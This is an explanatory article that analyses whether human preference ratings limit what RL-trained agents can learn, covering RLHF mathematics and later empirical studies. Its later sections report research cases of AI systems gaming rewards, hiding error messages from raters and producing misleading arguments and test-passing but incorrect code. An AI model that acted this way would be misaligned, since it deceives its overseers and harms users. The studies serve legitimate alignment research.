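# Does human judgement limit what an AI agent can learn? Preference rewards and environmental rewards compared

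## What is the claim that human judgement limits an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For the language models behind chatbots, much of the scoring has come from people, who read what the model wrote and say how good they think it is. David Silver and Richard Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), argue that this kind of scoring limits what an agent can learn. If the people scoring it don't recognize that a new method is better, the agent cannot learn that method. Silver and Sutton want the score to come from the measured consequences of the agent's actions instead.

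Silver and Sutton have both spent their careers on reinforcement learning. Silver worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind programs that mastered Go and chess, and Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Their essay is a short position paper, a preprint of a book chapter, and reports no new experiments. Its wording shifts between a modest claim and a sweeping one, so it needs careful reading.

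### How a doctor's scores train a health assistant

One example of an agent is a health assistant, a language model that advises people who sleep badly. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its answers, which here is a neural network. The policy assigns a probability to each possible answer. For a man who wakes at four every morning, it might suggest less coffee most of the time, a darker bedroom fairly often, and a later bedtime almost never. The *reward* is the number the agent is trained to maximize.

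One widely used family of training methods, policy gradients, turns rewards into learning with a single repeated step. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Sutton co-wrote, give the basic form, which without its time indices is:

θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*. The advantage, A, estimates how much better the action turned out than expected, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. The formula doesn't depend on where the reward came from, so a doctor's opinion and a reading from a sleep tracker enter it in the same way, as numbers.

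Suppose a doctor supplies the rewards. She is the *rater*, the person who scores or compares the agent's actions. Training needs far more scores than she has time to give, so the developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to score answers in her place. They show her pairs of answers to many questions and record which answer she prefers in each pair. They then fit the reward model so that the answers she preferred get higher scores. Usually, the predicted probability that she prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward model's score. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The developers then train the agent's policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

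The policy begins as a *starting model* that has already learned to write from a large amount of human text, and training usually keeps it close to that model. The policy also needs *exploration*, which means trying answers it does not already favour, because a reward can only strengthen an answer that the agent has given. For example, no scoring scheme can teach the assistant to suggest a later bedtime if it never tries that suggestion.

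The doctor in this arrangement never meets the man who wakes at four, and she does not learn whether he took the advice or how he slept. She judges the advice only by reading it. Silver and Sutton call this kind of judgement *prejudgement*.

### The argument in steps

The core of the case takes up one paragraph of the essay. With the tacit steps filled in, it goes as follows.

1. An agent trained by reinforcement learning comes to favour the actions that earn high reward.
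2. Language models of the present "human-centric" kind typically get their reward from prejudgement. An expert looks at the agent's action and decides whether it is good, or picks the best of several.
3. The expert decides before the action has had any consequences. The reward therefore records what the expert thinks of the action, and the action's real effect never enters it.
4. Some strategies are better than experts believe. These earn less than they deserve, and the agent learns to prefer others.
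5. Prejudgement therefore "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance": better strategies that the rater underappreciates stay out of the agent's reach.
6. A *grounded reward*, one computed from what happened in the environment after the action, does not pass through anybody's opinion of the action. A strategy that works earns a high reward even if every expert would have waved it away.
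7. Agents that are to find ideas far beyond existing human knowledge therefore need grounded rewards.

Silver and Sutton give examples from health, education and science, and in each they replace an expert's advance judgement with a measurement. They propose rewarding a health agent based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor based on the pupil's exam results. A science agent that works on global warming might get a reward based on observed carbon dioxide levels, and one that looks for stronger materials might get a reward based on tensile strength and Young's modulus (a measure of stiffness) from a materials simulator. The simulator example fits slightly less well, because people wrote the simulator using physics they already knew, and its rewards are grounded only to the extent that it is accurate.

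A later bedtime might help the man who wakes at four more than anything else, even if the doctor thinks it is a poor idea. In that case, under RLHF, the assistant gets a low score for suggesting it and becomes less likely to suggest it again. If the reward instead comes from a tracker on the man's wrist, the same suggestion leads to longer sleep and a higher score, regardless of the doctor's opinion.

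The argument depends on step 4 more than it seems to. Raters can be wrong about many things without imposing a ceiling on what the agent can learn, as long as they still rank the best strategy first. They impose one only when they rank a good strategy below a worse one.

Step 6 also depends on how well the reward tracks an action's *true value*, meaning how good its consequences are for the people it is meant to serve. Sleep duration is a *proxy* for true value, a measurable quantity used in its place, and the two can differ. For example, an assistant that steered everyone towards strong sedatives might score very well on hours slept. Getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want is called *reward hacking*. To address this, Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme in which users' feedback adjusts the choice of signals over time, but they grant that it comes with "no guarantee of perfect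 alignment". So a grounded reward removes one source of error, the expert's mistaken opinion of the action, but the measurement may still fit the goal poorly.

### The timing of the judgement

A person's opinion can be a grounded reward, so the distinction is not between people and instruments. In the essay's example, a user who reports whether a cake was tasty gives a grounded reward, but an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good does not. Both are giving opinions, but only the user's is based on eating the cake.

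Silver and Sutton add two similar reports, of how tired a person feels after exercise and how much a headache hurts. A person's report of a consequence they experienced can be called *grounded human feedback*. Such reports can be vague, and people misremember. But they contain information that did not exist when the expert read the recipe, so an agent can learn things from them that the expert could not have told it.

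By the same test, the doctor's score would be grounded if she examined the man a month later and scored how well he was doing, even though she would have the same training and the same prejudices. If a language model took her original place and marked the advice before anyone followed it, its score would be a prejudgement, even with no person involved. Silver and Sutton remark in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of what it experiences.

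The table below sorts eight common sources of reward by who judges and when. Silver and Sutton do not discuss written rubrics or AI judges, so those two rows extend their test.

| Source of reward | Who or what judges | When | Prejudged or grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison | A doctor picks the better of two pieces of advice | Before anyone follows the advice | Prejudged |
| Written rubric | Experts write a list of criteria; a person or a model marks the advice against it | Experts write the criteria before the agent acts; marking comes before anyone follows the advice | Prejudged |
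| AI judge | A language model scores the advice | Before anyone follows the advice | Prejudged, by a machine |
| Answer key | Experts settle the right answer; a program compares the agent's answer with it | Experts settle the answer before the agent acts; the comparison comes straight after | Unclear (see below) |
| Unit test | A programmer writes a test; a computer runs the agent's code against it | After the code has run | Grounded in what the code did |
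| Proof checker | A program checks each step against the rules of a formal logic | After the agent has written the proof | Grounded in the formal system |
| Sensor | A device measures heart rate, sleep or carbon dioxide | After the action has had its effect | Grounded |
| Later user report | The user says how the cake tasted or how the head feels | After the user has lived with the result | Grounded human feedback |

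Rewards given by an automatic check, such as an answer key, unit test or proof checker, are called *verifiable rewards*. The term describes how the reward is delivered, but not whether it is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense. The consequences that unit tests and proof checkers register are also small, such as code returning the right number or a proof going through. No test establishes whether the program was useful to the person who wanted it.

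The lower rows also involve human judgement. Somebody wrote the unit test and somebody decided that heart rate was worth measuring, and in doing so they judged in advance which consequences count. Silver and Sutton accept this and expect users to set the goals, but they object to people grading how the agent pursues them.

### A narrow claim and a broad one

The claim in step 5 is fairly narrow. It concerns strategies that the rater undervalues, and it is qualified by "usually". Four pages later, Silver and Sutton make a much broader claim, that human-centred reinforcement learning has imposed a different ceiling: "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This time they neither include "usually" nor mention the rater.

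The narrow claim limits an agent to strategies that a rater would score highly when shown them, while the broad claim limits it to strategies that people already know how to carry out. To get from the narrow claim to the broad one, we would have to assume that raters approve only of strategies somebody already knows.

There is no general reason why that should be so. Suppose the assistant proposes and explains a schedule of light and exercise that no clinic has ever tried. The idea is new to the doctor, but she finds the reasoning persuasive and gives it a high mark. If the schedule works, the agent has gone beyond existing human knowledge with a reward based on human prejudgement. This contradicts the broad claim. The narrow claim still stands, because the doctor did not undervalue the strategy. How often such cases arise is an empirical question, and the answer surely differs between fields.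 For example, a clever proof is easier to appreciate on sight than a treatment whose effects take ten years to show.

The sets can also differ in the other direction, because a rater is one person, or a few, and knows less than humanity does. If a sleep specialist would have recognised the later bedtime as excellent advice, the doctor's low score keeps the agent from learning something people already know. This may be the more common limit in practice, and finding a better rater is much easier than rebuilding the reward.

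Silver and Sutton's second argument for the broad claim concerns what agents inherit from human data in general. They suggest that an agent trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago in theistic terms, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. An agent cut off from the world would become an "echo chamber" of existing human beliefs. Silver made a related point in a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where, according to Physics World, he said that giving a system existing human knowledge leaves open AI's deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

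This history is hard to dispute. It makes a good case that somebody has to run experiments, but a weaker one that human raters limit what an agent can learn. Most of the people who accepted each new theory of physics were brought up on the old one, and many of them came to see that the new one was better once someone had shown them the theory and the evidence. The passage also concerns a system with no contact with the world, whereas an agent can have a human rater and still read the latest experimental results. The passage does support a more cautious sentence on the essay's first page, where Silver and Sutton write that imitating humans, "in isolation", has not produced superhuman ability across many important subjects and likely cannot.

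The narrow claim nearly follows from how reinforcement learning works, but how much it matters in practice is still an open question. The broad claim needs separate evidence.

### The awkward case of the answer key

The undecided row in the table is the answer key, a list of questions with their correct answers. An agent trained on one earns a reward whenever its final answer matches. Silver and Sutton put this method on the human side. In describing how language models learn to reason, they list training a model to match "the correct answer, as determined by human experts" among the practices of the era of human data, and they warn that such a model may pick up the experts' mistaken ways of thinking.

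Yet earlier in the same essay they cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the new era may have begun. They quote with approval its developers, who said they gave the model the right incentives and left it to work out problem-solving strategies by itself. Those incentives were largely rewards for answers that passed a check, such as a mathematics solution that ended in the known result or code that passed tests. The essay therefore presents the same kind of training both as a promising example of learning from experience and as a way of inheriting human error, and it doesn't reconcile the two.

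An answer key is used to check only the agent's final answer, so the agent is free to find a method that no expert has used, or that an expert would have marked down on reading it. The key therefore works like a grounded reward for methods, but like a human rater for answers. If the key is wrong, the agent learns the wrong answer, and if nobody knows the answer, there is no key to train on. Wrong keys are a small worry in school mathematics, because the experts are nearly always right, but they would have been a very large one in the physics of 5,000 years ago.

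An answer key does not fit neatly into the division between prejudgement and consequence. The experts settled the answers in advance, so by timing it is a prejudgement. But they judged the question and never saw the agent's attempt, so the mechanism in steps 3 and 4, where an expert looks at a good strategy and fails to appreciate it, cannot apply to the agent's method. Timing is a good guide to which rewards Silver and Sutton are worried about, but it does not settle every case, and here what the judge looks at matters just as much.

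### What the authors have done since

Both authors have since started companies built around learning from experience. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes Silver describing the aim of his company, Ineffable Intelligence, as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the London firm raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. In September it brought in six senior people as "cofounders", three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which could beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, between the funding and these appointments,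 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing. Searches of news coverage and preprints up to early October 2026 found no research results from Ineffable.

Sutton has worked more publicly and on a much smaller scale. He set out his programme in *The Oak Architecture*, an invited talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, which describes an agent in which every component keeps learning throughout the agent's life. In a lecture in May 2026 he was fairly guarded about whether an opposing approach will eventually supersede language models, saying "We just have to see" (The Tech, 2026). A month later he argued more bluntly that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot evaluate its own outputs and so cannot make real discoveries (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). In July he and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company,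 to found Oak Lab. The Decoder reports that the lab hopes eventually to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events unfold while drawing only 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

Oak Lab's first research post and an earlier paper by Sharifnassab and colleagues are both about how an agent should learn from a stream of experience, and neither compares an agent rewarded by its environment with one rewarded by human raters. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) describes the post, which tests a learning algorithm named NetworkIDBD against stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. The standard method adjusts all the weights in response to each error, so it learns noise along with the pattern. NetworkIDBD gives credit only to the signals that help with prediction, and in the lab's tests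 it found the pattern where the standard method failed. The paper by Sharifnassab and colleagues, which came out in April, before Oak Lab existed, is about the related problem of how large a step an agent should take when it learns from each moment once, as it happens, and stores nothing. Their method often performed about as well as methods that store and replay past experience.

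## How would a rater's mistakes limit what the agent learns?

Silver and Sutton's argument depends on the difference between an action's true value, U(a), and the rater's estimate of that value, J(a). With a standard model of how people choose and how training responds to their choices, we can calculate what an agent loses when the two values differ.

### From the rater's choices to the agent's policy

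A rater usually gives comparisons rather than numbers, so the model starts with how J turns into choices. Nobody judges the same thing in quite the same way twice. Suppose that the doctor's impression of each sleep plan is J plus a random wobble, and that the wobbles are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. She picks whichever plan makes the better impression at that moment. The difference between two such wobbles follows a logistic curve, so the chance that she prefers plan a to plan b is

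P(a over b) = e^J(a) / (e^J(a) + e^J(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(J(b) − J(a)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that the reward model uses, with J in place of the reward model's score.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of fitting that score, r. The developers choose r to minimise the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). For any one pair of plans, a and b, this average is smallest when the predicted chance of each choice equals how often the doctor makes it, which requires r(a) − r(b) = J(a) − J(b). Setting r(a) = J(a) + c, with the same constant c for every plan, satisfies this condition for all pairs at once. The paper notes that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training produces.

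With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough network, the reward model recovers J but not U. More comparisons from the same doctor would not bring it closer to U, because extra data averages out her random inconsistencies but not her opinions. Real raters also seem to have persistent opinions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research in which the variation in annotators' labels often has structure and is not merely noise.

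The last stage is the policy, π. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

E[r(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ p0)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, p0. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a) / p0(a)) over the actions that the policy takes, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. The number β sets the strength of the pull towards the starting model. The best policy under this objective is

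π*(a) = p0(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Rearranging the formula gives r(a) = β log(π*(a) / p0(a)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). No choice of policy affects the first term, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the result as a case of updating a belief, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

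Training therefore multiplies the odds of one plan against another by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. The formula doesn't depend on whether anyone already knows the plan, so it supports Silver and Sutton's narrow claim but not their broad one.

### Three sleep plans

Suppose the assistant that advises the man who wakes at four has three plans to choose from. The doctor prefers a darker bedroom and is wary of a later bedtime, which would in fact help him most. Between the two, she would choose the darker bedroom about 95% of the time. With β set to 1, the formula gives these results.

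| Plan | True value U | Doctor's estimate J | Starting probability | After training on J | After training on U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less coffee | 5 | 6 | 60% | 42% | 9.8% |
| Darker bedroom | 3 | 7 | 30% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Later bedtime | 9 | 4 | 10% | 0.9% | 89.5% |
| Expected true value | | | 4.8 | 3.9 | 8.6 |

Training on the doctor's opinion leaves the man worse off than no training at all. Before training, the assistant suggests a later bedtime one time in ten. Training on the doctor's opinion lowers that rate to about one in a hundred, while training on U raises it to nine in ten. No instrument measures true value directly, so the last column is an ideal that a grounded reward can only approach.

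Training harder, by lowering β to weaken the pull towards the starting model, makes the difference larger. If β falls from 1 to 0.5, the assistant trained on J drops from 3.9 to 3.4, while the one trained on U rises from 8.6 to almost 9. As β approaches zero, the assistant trained on J recommends a darker bedroom to everybody and scores exactly 3. A stronger pull therefore reduces both the harm from a wrong reward and the benefit from a correct one.

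### How much a mistake can cost

There is a simple limit on the damage. Let ε be the largest error, |U(a) − J(a)|, across all the available actions. Let a* be the action that is truly best and â the action that the rater values most. An agent that simply maximizes J chooses â, and the resulting loss is U(a*) − U(â). Adding and subtracting J gives

U(a*) − U(â) = [U(a*) − J(a*)] + [J(a*) − J(â)] + [J(â) − U(â)]

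The left bracket is the amount by which the rater undervalues the best action, which is at most ε. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because â has the highest J. The right bracket is the amount by which she overvalues her favourite, which is also at most ε. The loss is therefore at most 2ε.

In the sleep example, the doctor undervalues the later bedtime by 5, rates the darker bedroom 3 points above it, and overvalues the darker bedroom by 4. The loss is 5 − 3 + 4 = 6, which matches the difference between the true values, 9 and 3. Her largest error is 5, so the bound allows a loss of up to 10.

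As with the ceiling in Silver and Sutton's argument, errors matter here only where they change which action ranks first. A doctor who marked every plan four points too low would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. If the best plan beats the runner-up by more than 2ε, errors of up to ε cannot change which plan ranks first. When the pull is on, the policy spreads its choices over several plans, so mistakes about the lesser ones also matter a little. The 2ε bound still holds for the penalized objective by the same three-bracket argument, since an average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them.

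How useful this guarantee is depends on where the rater's errors are. If experts in a field are nearly right about everything, the limit a rater sets is close to the best that anyone could do, and replacing her would gain little. But ε covers every action the agent might propose, including plans unlike any the doctor has seen, and her worst mistakes are probably about those. The guarantee is therefore weak for the very plans that interest Silver and Sutton.

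The proof also doesn't depend on J coming from a person. If a sleep tracker supplies the score, the loss is at most twice the tracker's largest error. Replacing the doctor with a tracker helps when the tracker makes fewer mistakes that change which option scores highest. Only evidence about trackers and doctors can show whether it does.

### Four limits that are easy to confuse

An agent can fail to find the best plan even when the rater judges that plan correctly. Three things besides *rater error* (the gap between J and U) can limit what the agent learns.

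One is the *reward model's error on unfamiliar actions*, a gap between r and J. The fit described above recovers J only for the kinds of plan that the doctor has compared. Suppose the assistant proposes a forty-step bedtime routine, and the reward model scores it at 10 because longer plans usually won in the doctor's comparisons. The doctor would give it a 2, and its true value is 1. If the starting model suggests the routine 1% of the time, training on r raises that to 28%, and the expected true value falls to about 3.1. The doctor did not cause this, since she would have rejected the plan if she had seen it. Rafailov and colleagues say that one reason for the penalty is to keep the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate. Experiments with language models have measured how performance declines when training pushes the policy too far beyond those kinds of answer.

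The *pull towards the starting model* limits what the agent learns even when the reward has no errors. Suppose the starting probabilities in the sleep example were 60% for less coffee, 40% for a darker bedroom and one in a million for a later bedtime. The expected true value before training would be 4.2, and training directly on U, with no rater, would raise it only to about 4.8. The later bedtime is worth four points more than less coffee, so training at β = 1 multiplies its odds relative to less coffee by e⁴, or about 55. Those odds would have to rise by a factor of 600,000 for the two to be equally likely. The trained assistant would therefore suggest a later bedtime about once in every 12,000 answers. It would become the most likely suggestion only if β were below about 0.3.

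Even then, the formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion, and *poor exploration* can keep a real agent from getting there. If an assistant suggests a later bedtime once in a million answers on average, it has less than a 10% chance of suggesting it at all in 100,000 answers, and it can't learn from a suggestion it never makes. Silver and Sutton want to bring back older reinforcement learning tools, including exploration methods "driven by optimism or curiosity". Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning in practice takes language models beyond what their starting models could already do.

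A grounded reward removes rater error but adds any error in the measurement. It also removes the reward model's error if the measurement is used directly in training, which may be hard to arrange. If the sleep readings take a month to arrive, the developers will be tempted to train a network to predict them, and that network can misjudge an unfamiliar plan just as a model of the doctor can. The scheme that Silver and Sutton sketch does not fully avoid this problem either, because a neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment.

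Grounding the reward does not change the pull or the agent's exploration. When an agent with a grounded reward outperforms one that learned from raters, the cause may be the reward, a weaker pull, or wider exploration. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to change only the reward.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The model so far assumes the doctor makes errors but doesn't explain why. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives errors from the rater's limited view. The rater knows what she wants and reasons about it consistently, but she sees only an incomplete record. She forms a belief about what probably happened and scores the record by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then favours the policy whose records look best to her.

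Their main example is an assistant that installs graphics software on a user's computer while the rater reads the log. The installation may fail, and the assistant can suppress the error messages. A log that does not mention the software is ambiguous, because the assistant may have hidden a failure or may never have tried. Suppose a visible failure loses 5 points and a hidden one loses 5 + h, where h is the extra penalty for hiding it. If the rater believes with probability q that a silent log conceals a failure, she scores it at −q(5 + h). The assistant therefore scores better by hiding a failure whenever q is below 5 / (5 + h). That threshold is one half when h = 5, and with no extra penalty it rises to 1, so hiding helps unless the rater is certain a failure was concealed. In simulations, the learned behaviour switched at the predicted threshold.

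Lang and colleagues prove that such failures come in two forms. The rater's estimate equals the true value plus any overestimate minus any underestimate. If the policy that looks best to her is not the best one, and the best one does not look best, then the policy that looks best must raise her overestimates or lower her underestimates relative to the best policy. They call raising overestimates *deceptive inflation*, which includes hiding errors. Lowering underestimates at the expense of the real goal is *overjustification*. They give the example of a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she has worked, which leaves no time to plan what to do next.

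Prejudgement is an extreme case of this, since the doctor sees the advice and none of its effects. In principle, a rater who knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the world would score it correctly without observing anything. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, but it shows that early judgement does harm only when the rater predicts badly. Waiting for the consequences helps only if the rater can see them. In the software example, she gives her verdict after the event and still gets it wrong.

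*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalises another advantage of waiting. It distinguishes the *foresight value* of a conversation, which is the benefit a person expects given their beliefs when it ends, from its *hindsight value*, which depends on a model of how things turn out. The agent's words shape the person's beliefs, so they can raise the foresight value while the outcome stays the same or gets worse. In the terms used above, each wording of the advice is a separate action, and training on J favours wordings that oversell. A person who scores the advice after experiencing its consequences gives no credit for overselling. Since real consequences can take a long time or do harm, *RLHS* proposes showing raters simulated ones. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the agent's words cannot bias it in the agent's favour because the model that produces it does not receive the conversation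 as input.

Lang and colleagues find that developers can sometimes correct for what the rater cannot see. But even if they know her beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons, the developers may be unable to tell apart the values she places on two outcomes that look identical to her. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so her choices reveal only an average of the two values. When no such ambiguity remains, the developers can work out what she wants from the comparisons, and small mistakes about her beliefs lead to only small mistakes about her goals. In four small simulated cases, the corrected method found the best policy three times and ordinary RLHF never did, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) likewise cites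 work in which modelling people's systematic irrationality improved the reward that a learner inferred from their behaviour.

These corrections all require somebody to know how the rater goes wrong. That is plausible when a log has missing lines, but much less so for the later bedtime, where the developers have no reason to think the doctor is mistaken.

### Raters with limited attention

A rater can also have all the evidence and fail to take it in. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, changes the Bradley-Terry model to allow for this. In the standard version, the log-odds that she prefers one answer to another equal the difference in their values. Xing multiplies that difference by an attention weight, w, which varies between comparisons, and adds a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format.

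Raters may split almost evenly between two answers for two reasons. The answers may be *close* in value, or the difference may be large but *hidden*, because noticing it takes more effort than raters put in. The ordinary reward model treats both cases as a small difference in value. An excellent plan whose merits are hard to see therefore scores barely above a mediocre one, even if every rater would choose the excellent plan after an hour's thought.

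Collecting more labels is a poor way to compensate for a rater's inattention. Xing proves that the number of comparisons needed to establish which answer is better grows at least in proportion to 1 / (w² · difference²), where w is the rater's attention. Halving attention therefore quadruples this minimum, and at zero attention no number of comparisons is enough. A better fitting method can't solve the problem in general either, because many combinations of value, attention and habit could produce the same choices.

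One of Xing's examples weakens the claim that a rater who ranks the best strategy first doesn't limit what the agent learns. Take three answers, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right in every comparison. But the reward model has to place all three answers on a single scale, and the lopsided result between B and C pushes B above A. An agent that maximizes this reward learns to give B, even though most raters prefer A. Even unlimited data wouldn't correct this mistake, because it comes from how the reward model is fitted.

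Limited evidence suggests that real preferences behave like this. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers, and kept 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models. If one scale could account for all the win rates, chance would leave about 2.5% of the pattern unexplained. The actual figure was 4.2%, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The misfit is small, and it weakens when Xing counts ties as half-wins. It could also come from pooling different people's votes on different questions, even if nobody's attention lapsed.

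Xing's other test used an older experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was nearer to a target angle. Participants' sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times varied with it, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. Xing suggests that firms that collect preference labels should also release response times, which might help to distinguish a close comparison from one where the raters missed something. The experiment didn't involve judging medical advice, though, and a doctor who overlooks the merits of a later bedtime may well do so quickly.

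## What happens when language models are trained to please raters?

Most requests to chatbots have no agreed measure of success, so it is hard to tell whether an answer that pleased someone also helped them. Researchers who want to compare approval with true value have to choose tasks where they can measure the two separately. An early and careful attempt avoided this difficulty by not involving people.

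### A reward model in place of the rater

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far developers can optimize a policy against a reward model before the results get worse. Paying people to score every version of the policy would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. Then they optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold scores.

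The small reward model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, then peaked and fell.

Gao and colleagues saw this with two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured how far each method had moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two short formulas fitted the gold score, G:

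best-of-n: G = d(k − m·d)

reinforcement learning: G = d(k − m·log d)

The values of k and m are fitted to the data and differ between the methods. Roughly, k captures the gain from optimizing and m captures the damage. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = k/(2m) for best-of-n and at d = e^(k/m − 1) for reinforcement learning. The policy has lost everything it gained at twice the peak distance for best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

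Bigger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores, although the reward model learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model made it stop earlier on the same curve, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

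The fall in the gold score is hard to explain unless the reward model makes serious errors, such as a few enormous ones or consistent overrating of one kind of answer. If its errors were random, modest in size and unrelated to quality, the gold score would rise more slowly than the reward model's score but would never fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the original experiment as the closest empirical precursor to its own theory.

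This experiment measures the gap between the reward model, r, and the rater it imitates, J. The rater here is right by definition, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the rater is wrong.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human raters and tasks with known answers. In the first task, a model reads a long passage, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. They tried two reward models here, one trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The second task was programming. A pilot study had found that people usually check a program with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set. A program counted as correct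 only if it passed all the tests, 34 on average.

The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. These evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
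|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The evaluators still made an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly more time on programs written after training than on those written before. But the flaws in the answers had become harder to spot. The trained policy invented plausible statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on writing tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the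 official ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies using actual correctness as the reward. Those policies got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This is close to the experiment proposed in the previous section, in which only the reward changes.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the reading result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward an argument for sounding good, and the policy could not learn to answer correctly. When they ran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

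Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both the policy and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but perhaps not everything that went wrong in the original experiment. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many developers shorten texts in training, and that they withheld the passage deliberately because people short of time cannot check long documents either.

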